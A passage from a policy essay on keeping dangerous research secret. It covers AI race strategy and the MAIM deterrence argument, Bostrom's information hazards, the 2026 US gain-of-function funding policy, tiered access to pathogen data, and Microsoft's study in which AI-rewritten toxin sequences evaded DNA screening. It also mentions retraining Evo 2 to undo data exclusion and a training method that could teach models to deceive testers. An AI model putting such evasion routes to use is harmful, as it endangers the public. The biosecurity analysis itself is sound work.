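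The size of the slowdown may become clearer soon. A task force of about 40 people from across the industry is trying to make the highest level of security available to American laboratories within three years, according to one of its leaders in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. If the task force can reduce the slowdown to around 10%, Aschenbrenner's case will be much stronger.

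### What rivals would do about it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke a rival to attack, rather than only try to catch up. None of the three is a natural opponent of American power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

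Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that China would have reason to stop an American project to build superintelligent AI before it finished, whether or not China expected it to work. If the United States lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, including China, and if it kept control, China would be at its mercy. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

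*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state probably could not fully protect a secret AI project from its rivals. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Satellites would spot the compound, and many of the top researchers the project would need are Chinese nationals. Moving the computers deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

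Hendrycks and colleagues want tight security around AI model weights that could help terrorists make weapons. But they also want rival states to see enough of each other's data centres to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, because a state that cannot tell might attack both. They suggest that AI systems could one day inspect the sites and report only whether each one complies, so that neither side would learn the other's methods.

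The historical evidence on whether states would sabotage a rival's AI project is mixed. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025, but neither target could strike back with nuclear weapons. Great powers have so far been more willing to discuss preventive attacks on each other than to carry them out. MAIM is therefore less certain than the paper suggests by calling it the default, although even a modest chance of an attack makes a bid for dominance much less attractive.

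Better security could also make an attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles. A rival frightened by a perfectly secure laboratory would have to bomb it or accept defeat. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because the isolated networks and careful vetting that keep out spies also keep out saboteurs.

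A reply published in July 2024, *Against Aschenbrenner*, goes further and argues that his way of describing the world helps to bring it about. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who blamed the failure to remove existential threats in the twentieth century on leaders' habit of securing their own nation instead of humanity. It is hard to test whether one essay has such an effect, but a Chinese strategist could use Aschenbrenner's reasoning to argue that China must get ahead in secret because the Americans would misuse superintelligence.

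Aschenbrenner gave two reasons to think China would use superintelligence worse than the United States would. He expected China to skip safety precautions in a close race, but he also thought the United States would have to take enormous risks in one. A close race makes any country hurry, so this is weak evidence about China in particular. His political argument is stronger. A one-party state that controlled superintelligence might never lose power, which would give people in many countries a reason to prefer an American lead.

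### Openness as a way to win

A state that cares only about its own advantage may still want to give technology away. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, though it left the decision to them. It reasoned that these models could become a global standard in business and academic research, and the rest of the world would then build on American technology. It also promised to help companies protect their innovations from hackers and disloyal employees.

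A company can follow both policies by releasing a model slightly less advanced than its best one to gain users abroad, while keeping its newest methods secret. A country that is behind has even more reason to publish, since it has fewer secrets worth keeping and can undercut the leader's prices.

It is uncertain how much a country gains from releasing AI models openly, because rivals can download them too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed the question after President Biden's order on AI in October 2023. It noted that much of the open-source community works in the United States and allied countries, which may therefore benefit most from open models. But adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a release could help China get around the export controls on chips. CSET considered it unclear how much open models help either side.

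By 2026 American politicians were worrying that China was using the same strategy. USCC's *Two Loops* links China's open approach to AI with its industrial dominance. The House committees described open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese plan to make other countries dependent, and called for an American alternative. They compared Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, even after Congress's intelligence committee warned against it in 2012, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions.

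The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the maker's permission, and can switch to another model more easily than a carrier can replace its masts. The committees make a stronger point when they say that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Both governments now treat giving models away as a source of national power, so anyone who assumes that secrecy is always the patriotic choice has to explain why the governments are wrong.

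### Where the argument applies

Secrecy for national advantage makes most sense for a weapon, or for a technology that could decide a war. The country that has it would lose its advantage if an enemy copied it, and is not harmed by the enemy's lack of it. If a rival air force cannot build a stealth bomber, no other country is worse off.

The argument is weak when a rival's failure to protect itself would harm everyone. In the earlier example of sharing a defence, the holder had a selfish reason to help because the disease was contagious. The risk of nuclear accidents gives countries a similar reason. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit its own. They still kept the design of the weapons secret.

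AI laboratories hold both kinds of knowledge. Suppose an American company finds that a popular training method teaches models to deceive the people who test them. If it hides this from Chinese developers, they may lose control of a powerful system, and the consequences would reach other countries. Aschenbrenner's own fears about superintelligence are a good reason to share such a finding, even with a rival he wants to beat.

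Some safety techniques also make a model more useful. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. A government that wants to share safety work and keep the rest secret will find many results that belong in both groups. It should at least share warnings, because a rival can do little with the news that a method is dangerous except avoid it or study the danger.

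### Whose advantage

A state, its government officials and its citizens have different interests, though people who argue for national advantage often speak as if these were the same. The state gains when it becomes stronger than its rivals. Its officials also want to keep their jobs and avoid embarrassment, while its citizens want to be safe from their own government as well as from foreign ones.

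Officials can therefore use national security to protect themselves. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, told staff to classify any papers on human experiments that might turn public opinion against the Commission or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected some hospital patients with plutonium without properly telling them what it was. Hiding this gave the United States no advantage over the Soviet Union, and it kept the victims from seeking redress.

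Companies have their own interests too. When Helberg helped recommend a national AGI programme, he was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. That is a reason to ask for better evidence than the Commission gave, though it does not make his argument wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to build a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. A secret national project would give that power to a few officials and engineers, and the people best placed to object would face prison for speaking out. Americans who want their country to stay ahead of China still have good reason to insist that Congress, the courts and some independent experts can see what the project is doing.

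## The case for not producing or not publishing knowledge that endangers everyone

Some scientists and philosophers would keep certain knowledge from everyone, including their own government and its allies, and would sometimes prefer that nobody produced it at all. They want to protect everyone, so they would be relieved if the knowledge vanished from every file and memory, whereas a government that keeps secrets for national advantage would lose an asset.

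Suppose a laboratory found a way to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. A resistant strain would spread across borders, so the country that knew how to make it would gain little over its rivals, and its own people would be in danger if the virus escaped or an insider stole it. Security clearances do not remove the danger from insiders. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

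*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) points out that even a state that cares only about its own strength may do better not to make a discovery. Bostrom imagines a country that is far ahead in military technology but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemies. If it invents new generations faster, they leak faster, so its lead stays the same while both sides end up with more destructive weapons. Invention may also run out at some point, and then everyone catches up. Bostrom advises such a country to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The argument depends on leakage, so a country that could keep several generations secret would have less reason to hold back.

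### How true information can do harm

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by what spreads. Four of his types matter most here, and the example of a family that keeps its biscuits in a locked tin on a high shelf can illustrate them.

A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.

An idea hazard is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without the details, because some people can work out the rest. The idea of building a bomb that uses nuclear fission might be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, and news that somebody has built one is even more useful.

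An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to something they already know. Bostrom worried that if governments constantly talk about defending against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon.

A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. If an older sister calmly helps herself to a biscuit, the younger children learn how to behave without being told. Among adults, a template can be a bad role model or a way of organising a company that a competitor imitates.

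An editor who cuts the methods from a paper deals with the data hazard but leaves the idea in print, and may add an attention hazard by making the cut publicly. When the British government tried to ban Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s, the book, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller. Bostrom's list of information hazards helps people see what a restriction would miss, but they can't use it to decide whether to impose one, because he did not try to measure how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

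### What a delay is for

The fact that nobody can recall a published paper is a reason to wait only if somebody will learn something in the meantime.

Suppose that delaying a paper by a year loses 10 units of benefit, and that the paper has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. If the danger is real, a year of study has a 50% chance of revealing it. Waiting then prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 units of harm, well above the 10 units of lost benefit. If nobody studies the question during that year, waiting prevents no harm and still loses the 10 units. With these numbers, the delay is justified only if the study has at least a 10% chance of detecting the danger.

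*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which secrecy hindered research. The scientists who reported a new botulinum toxin in 2013 withheld its gene sequence because no antitoxin against it existed. But without the sequence, few other groups could develop an antitoxin or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin resembled two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Withholding the sequence had probably prolonged the false alarm.

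Delay can also do permanent harm. If withholding findings delays a treatment by a year, publishing the research later does not help the patients who died waiting.

### When any one group can release a result

Several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time, which makes release more likely than any of them might expect. Suppose n groups have a result that would do more harm than good if released. Each group decides for itself and has a probability p of wrongly judging that release is safe.

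One group keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. If the groups judge independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each group that could publish a dangerous finding independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one publishes is 10% with one group, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The probability rises even though every group is as careful as before, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic group. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

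In 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether uranium gives off enough neutrons for a chain reaction, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its measurements anyway. Szilard and his colleagues then had little reason to withhold their own results, and they published too.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's proposed remedy is for each group to defer to the others, for example by publishing only if most of them agree. With five groups, at least three would then have to make the same mistake, which is much less likely than one making it. The benefit shrinks when the groups' mistakes are correlated, as they may well be among people who trained in the same field and read the same papers.

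| Number of groups | How their judgements are related | Chance of release if any group can publish | Chance of release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | Independent | 65% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10 | Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 38% | 5% |
| 10 | Always identical | 10% | 10% |

If all ten groups always think alike, the curse disappears, but voting no longer helps either, because they all make the same mistakes. Such groups would learn more from someone with a different background, such as a security specialist who can tell virologists what terrorists have tried.

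A group can sometimes apply the remedy without a vote. If it learns that nine other groups got the same result and kept quiet, it should ask what they noticed. Their silence is only weak evidence of danger, though, since they may have found the result uninteresting.

The same arithmetic applies to suppression. Suppose a result would do more good than harm, but any one of five reviewers can block it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. People who take the unilateralist's curse seriously should be wary of giving every reviewer a veto, even though a blocked paper might still come out later. A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, as long as a typical group is right more often than wrong and the groups don't all think alike.

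### Asking before the experiment

By the time a scientist has finished a paper, the dangerous work is done, and a public dispute over whether to publish it draws attackers' attention to it. Such a dispute made the two H5N1 papers famous. Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to predict, before they start, which work is likely to produce an information hazard. They then want scientists to describe how much the result would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in whatever way most favours the good ones, a rule taken from Lewis's reply to Kantrowitz.

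The paper gives some guidance on estimating the danger. A result is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what is already widely available. If a weapon requires several discoveries, publishing one of them does little harm while most of the others are unknown. The hardest discovery to make is the most dangerous to publish, and it may be an innocent-looking technique that makes all kinds of laboratory work easier. Information is also more dangerous when it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or skill. A harmless gene sequence can become dangerous once building a virus from it is cheap.

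The danger of publishing an easy discovery depends largely on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers, such as states with weapons programmes, probably know of it already or will soon make it themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. But if the threat comes from many unskilled people, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery alone, and publishing it could help them.

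Lewis and colleagues applied this reasoning to an Australian experiment from 2001. Researchers who wanted to control the mouse population had added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, partly because somebody else might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. The paper also led scientists to work on drugs against smallpox, since it suggested that a vaccine might not be enough. Others thought the paper should never have been published, and another group at the same institution said the researchers could have predicted the result and should not have done the experiment.

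By the paper's reasoning, disclosing the mousepox result needed a stronger justification than disclosing the botulinum sequence. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, while the toxin would at worst have been a weapon of terror. Even states have struggled to spread such toxins among many people. This seems right, but the principles set no threshold, so two careful people could apply them to mousepox and disagree.

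Attempts to reduce danger can also backfire. When countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. According to Lewis and colleagues, American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

### Stopping the work in public

A ban on a dangerous experiment, unlike a ban on publishing its result, does not require anyone to keep a secret. Supporters of the ban can explain it openly, critics can answer them without a security clearance, and scientists abroad can adopt the same rule.

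The best-known example began in July 1974, when a committee led by the American biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. The committee worried that bacteria carrying new genes, including some from tumour viruses, might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the risk, but not to do a few of the most dangerous experiments.

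The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines the following year. They have lasted nearly half a century. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while reducing administrative requirements for low-risk research.

The pause lasted only about seven months and seems to have done little harm. Drug companies were soon using the technique to make human insulin. Scientists did not know in 1974 that the accidents people feared would not happen, and they used the time to work out precautions. The pause was easier to keep because few laboratories had the technique and most of them relied on public money.

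The Asilomar conference did nothing about people who wanted to cause harm, and its organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used genetic engineering to develop weapons. A voluntary ban therefore protects much better against accidents and well-meaning mistakes than against a hostile government.

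### The warning about mirror organisms

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists called for a ban on creating mirror organisms, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be a cell built from the opposite forms.

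Scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away, and they wanted funders to refuse to support the attempt unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

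The announcement was an obvious attention hazard. It publicized the possibility that a little-known project might produce a catastrophe, and a technical report of about 300 pages explained why. Someone who cared only about keeping the idea from attackers might have preferred to ask the few relevant laboratories privately to stop.

The case for going public was still strong. The scientists most likely to build a mirror cell were well-meaning people who did not know it was dangerous, and new ones could enter the field at any time. A private request would not have reached them, and funders could hardly adopt a rule without giving a reason. By the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues, the difficulty of the work also favoured disclosure, because anyone able to build a mirror cell would need a sophisticated laboratory and could probably work out the danger without help. This will become less true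 as the tools improve, and the published warning will still be available. The group was betting that by then rules would exist and fewer laboratories would be trying to build mirror cells.

Scientists still disagree about the ban. Some think it is premature, according to Huxiu's translation of a *Science* report (2026). The United States has nevertheless included mirror organisms in a much broader ban on funding dangerous biological research.

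### The American policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it eight days later. It follows an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

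1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
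7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The ban covers work with one of these outcomes only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to farming. According to a footnote, people should weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and other countermeasures against those consequences. Applying the ban's definition therefore requires a judgement about harms and benefits, so two reviewers could classify the same experiment differently.

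The list of outcomes itself reveals little. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes that most of the outcomes had already appeared in a 2004 report. He strongly supports the policy and particularly welcomes the footnote on mirror organisms.

If a project might produce one of the outcomes, a federal agency can fund it only after a new independent body has reviewed it. This body will serve the whole government, and its members will come from fields such as microbiology, ethics, national security and law enforcement. It will publish its members' names and an annual report, and should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. It must make sure that the project has changed enough to stay outside the ban. It may also check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raises no such concern. Huxiu's translation quotes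 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, as arguing that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own work.

Researchers who accidentally produce a banned result must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institution can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy is severe, but it is a condition of receiving public money. A university that receives federal life-science funds must report privately funded work of this kind, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company that takes no federal money can continue. The White House acknowledges that stopping everyone would require a new law. Without one, the unilateralist's curse still applies to privately funded laboratories, because any one of them can do an experiment that every federal agency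 has refused to support.

### Designs, papers and countries

The policy does not forbid purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the White House did not ban AI from hazardous projects.

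This exemption protects much ordinary research, since biologists use the same kinds of software to design drugs. But a computer file that describes a dangerous virus is a data hazard even before anyone makes the virus, because a stranger could do the laboratory work. Lewis and colleagues complained in 2018 that biosecurity rules concentrated on physical materials and neglected information, and this part of the new policy has the same weakness.

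*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), mostly gives advice on publication. It suggests that journals set up procedures for papers on potentially dangerous work and consider reviewing them more strictly than usual. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The policy states that the government does not intend to impede publication. However, a funding agreement can require steps to limit the spread of information, and institutions must avoid releasing anything that compromises national security. Depending on how agencies use these provisions, they could conflict with Reagan's 1985 directive, which rules out most restrictions short of classification.

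A separate ban forbids federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and for research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. The government has to publish a list of them. The ban covers all life-science research, however harmless, while the previous policy barred funding for work in certain countries only if it fell into two categories of especially risky research. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, list those countries as North Korea, Iran, Russia, China, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

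| Provision | Whom it mainly serves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No funding for the seven outcomes | Everyone | A dangerous strain can spread from any country to all the others |
| Safety checks on other foreign laboratories that receive American money | Everyone | An accident abroad is as dangerous as one at home |
| No funding in countries of concern | The United States | The ban applies even if the research is safe |
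| Faster review of projects critical to national security | The United States | The government's own needs decide which projects qualify |

The ban on countries of concern may make the world less safe. The policy counts renovating high-security laboratories as life-science research, so an American agency could not pay to repair a leaking one in China. A defender could argue that the ban protects everyone because American officials cannot easily inspect Chinese laboratories, but agencies could have used the policy's separate rule for countries with poor oversight.

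### What the critics say

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, has argued for years that governments should control risky pathogen research more strictly. When Trump signed the order in May 2025, Lipsitch cautiously supported it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. He is less sure about the resulting policy, and says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which summarises a report in *Science*, that the ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

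Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, is more hostile to the policy. She told *Science* that she thought it was "intended to put a chill" on all research into infectious diseases. Gronvall took the danger seriously enough to co-write the 2018 paper on information hazards, but she has long thought that officials worry too much about laboratories. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), she argued that research poses far less danger than the viruses evolving in nature.

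She also objects that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The penalties strengthen this objection, because a researcher who fails to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous risks five years without federal money, and the safest response is to choose another subject.

The projects that NIH has already stopped suggest that these worries are justified. According to Huxiu's translation, 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 are still on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause an explosive new pandemic. Some of the other paused projects study antibodies and do not use a pathogen directly.

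The number of reviews could add to the problem. A project has to satisfy the researcher, a university committee, the funding agency and the new federal body. If each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe project, about a third of safe projects would never start. In practice their judgements would be correlated, and nobody knows the true error rate, but adding reviewers makes it easier to stop good work as well as bad.

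The American Society for Microbiology (2026) said that stopping research in such broad categories would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. The gap was that the same agencies both chose projects and judged their risks, which gave them a reason to approve what they had already decided to fund.

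Wain-Hobson (2026) answers the critics in *Headwinds and harm*. He agrees that scientists must study dangerous viruses that already exist. When an Andes hantavirus outbreak struck a cruise ship, they could advise the public because earlier research had shown that the virus passes between people, though not easily. But he sees no such need to make natural viruses more dangerous, and challenges his opponents to name a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from doing so. This is a fair challenge to anyone defending the most dangerous experiments, but it does not justify stopping work on tuberculosis or antibodies, where the policy's vague wording does harm.

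### Waiting for the guidance

Agencies are supposed to clear up the policy's vagueness in their implementation guidance, which will assign responsibilities and explain how reviewers should decide. One section of the policy gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue it, and another gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and says that NIH will keep the paused projects on hold until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused because NIH had not yet set its own requirements.

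RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that both human experts and AI systems could apply. Clear criteria would help a tuberculosis researcher know in advance whether an experiment is acceptable. But they would also bring back some of the weakness of the old rules, which relied on lists of pathogens and experiments and could miss an unlisted danger. A sensible compromise would be to publish worked examples of what agencies will and will not fund, and to leave unusual cases to the review body. The examples could describe experiments in general terms, which would guide researchers while giving an attacker little information beyond what the policy already reveals.

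## The case for graded access

Graded access is an alternative to sharing research with everyone or no one. A gatekeeper checks who people are before giving them material, and gives the more sensitive material to fewer people. A ban on dangerous research keeps the results from vaccine designers as well as from terrorists. Supporters of graded access argue that most of the benefit of openness comes from people whom a gatekeeper can identify. Scientists who might turn data on a virus into a vaccine, for example, usually have an employer and published work, which help a gatekeeper confirm who they are and what they need.

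Suppose publishing a dataset would bring 100 units of benefit and some expected harm. A gatekeeper who admits only known researchers preserves 90 of those units and prevents four-fifths of the harm, but the checks themselves take away 10 units.

| Situation | Publish to everyone | Give to approved people | Give to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of 20 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Expected harm of 80 | 20 | 64 | 0 |
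| Expected harm of 80, and slow checks lose half the benefit | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Expected harm of 80, and an approved user leaks everything | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected harm of 500 | −400 | −20 | 0 |

Graded access works best for material that is dangerous but not catastrophic. If the danger is slight, the burden of the checks outweighs the harm they prevent. If it is extreme, even approved people should not have the material, because the harm that the checks fail to prevent outweighs any good those people could do with it. Graded access also loses most of its advantage when the checks are slow.

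### Pathogen data in five levels

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Axios that these models worry her more than ordinary chatbots do (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, proposed that governments limit public access to a small subset of new pathogen data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed a general appeal to prevent the misuse of biological AI, after a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

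The case for controlling data rests on a few early experiments. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, and both models then did worse at tasks involving viruses. But anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers got around the safeguard by retraining the model on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Predicting is easier than designing a working virus, but the experiment suggests that leaving dangerous data out of a model achieves little while anyone else can download that data.

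*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
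| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | The provider logs access, limits downloads and watches for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade tests | Users also prove their identity and log in with a hardware key |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist immunity and treatment | The provider also approves each use, and the data stay on a secure system |
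| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse in these respects than known natural strains | The provider also screens users in advance and keeps fuller records |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that scientists use a simple tool to classify their data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The proposal includes the deadline and the appeal because committees handling human genetic data at NIH can take months to answer a request, and researchers can seldom challenge the answer.

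At levels 3 and 4, an approved researcher would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. The researcher submits a program to run there, and only results that pass a safety check leave the system. OpenSAFELY already works this way with English health records. Logs record who used which data, when and how. Software could also flag suspicious behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job.

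The proposal needs several things that do not yet exist. Trusted research environments have worked well for medical statistics, but nobody has shown that they work for training large AI models, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform. They also want the rules to cover privately funded scientists, whom the American policy of July 2026 leaves out. They think the scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar.

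It also assumes that AI models learn too little from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore reserve the strictest levels mostly for functional data, which link a virus's genes to its behaviour. But they acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If this approach works well enough for dangerous viruses, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data.

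During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible. This is sensible, since Moderna could not have designed its COVID-19 vaccine so quickly without a public sequence. But nobody can withdraw the data once it is public, so each outbreak would permanently remove some material from the scheme.

The United States has not adopted the proposal. Pannu (2025) asked Congress to have the White House science office design a framework for biological data. In May 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) still described federal biological data as fragmented, with agencies using incompatible agreements.

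### The redesigned toxins

Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, and his colleagues faced the problem of releasing dangerous data in practice. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. The team used AI tools to change the sequence of ricin, a potent toxin, while trying to preserve its structure. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that thousands of the rewritten versions got past the software at two large suppliers. The team then did the same with 72 proteins, 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, and helped improve the software. The team predicted the structures by computer, so the study did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would work.

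The team wanted to publish in *Science*, but the data that makers of screening software need would also show an attacker what gets past it. The team held back some details and explained why, but the journal's reviewers still asked for them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. Researchers who want the sensitive material apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, and state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality, then receive material from the tier they need.

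The authors set the tiers by asking how much each item would help someone who already had the open-source design tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained on a Microsoft podcast that the rewritten sequences might save an attacker a little work, while a list showing which of them the software had caught would save quite a bit more. The authors also put some of their code in a restricted tier. Judging details by the danger they added, rather than by how alarming they sounded, also let the authors publish more. The October 2025 paper contains a lot of information that they had left out of a draft posted in December 2024.

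A similar channel might have shortened the 2013 false alarm over the botulinum toxin by giving other laboratories an early chance to check the claim.

This kind of release needs a gatekeeper that can still handle applications in 20 years. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules allow another trusted organisation to take over, and they allow IBBIS to declassify material once the danger has fallen. The scheme's weakness is that approved users receive files. IBBIS knows from the applications who has them, but after that it relies mainly on a signed promise.

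### Telling the maker first

Before publishing anything, Wittmann's team borrowed a procedure from computer security called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to produce a fix before telling the public.

The person who finds a software flaw chooses whom to tell, so nobody has to apply for access. The finder sends the software's maker a dated report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the maker checks that it is real. If many companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can bring them together. When the fix is ready, the maker releases it with a short public warning, and the flaw is listed in a public catalogue. The full technical details are usually published later.

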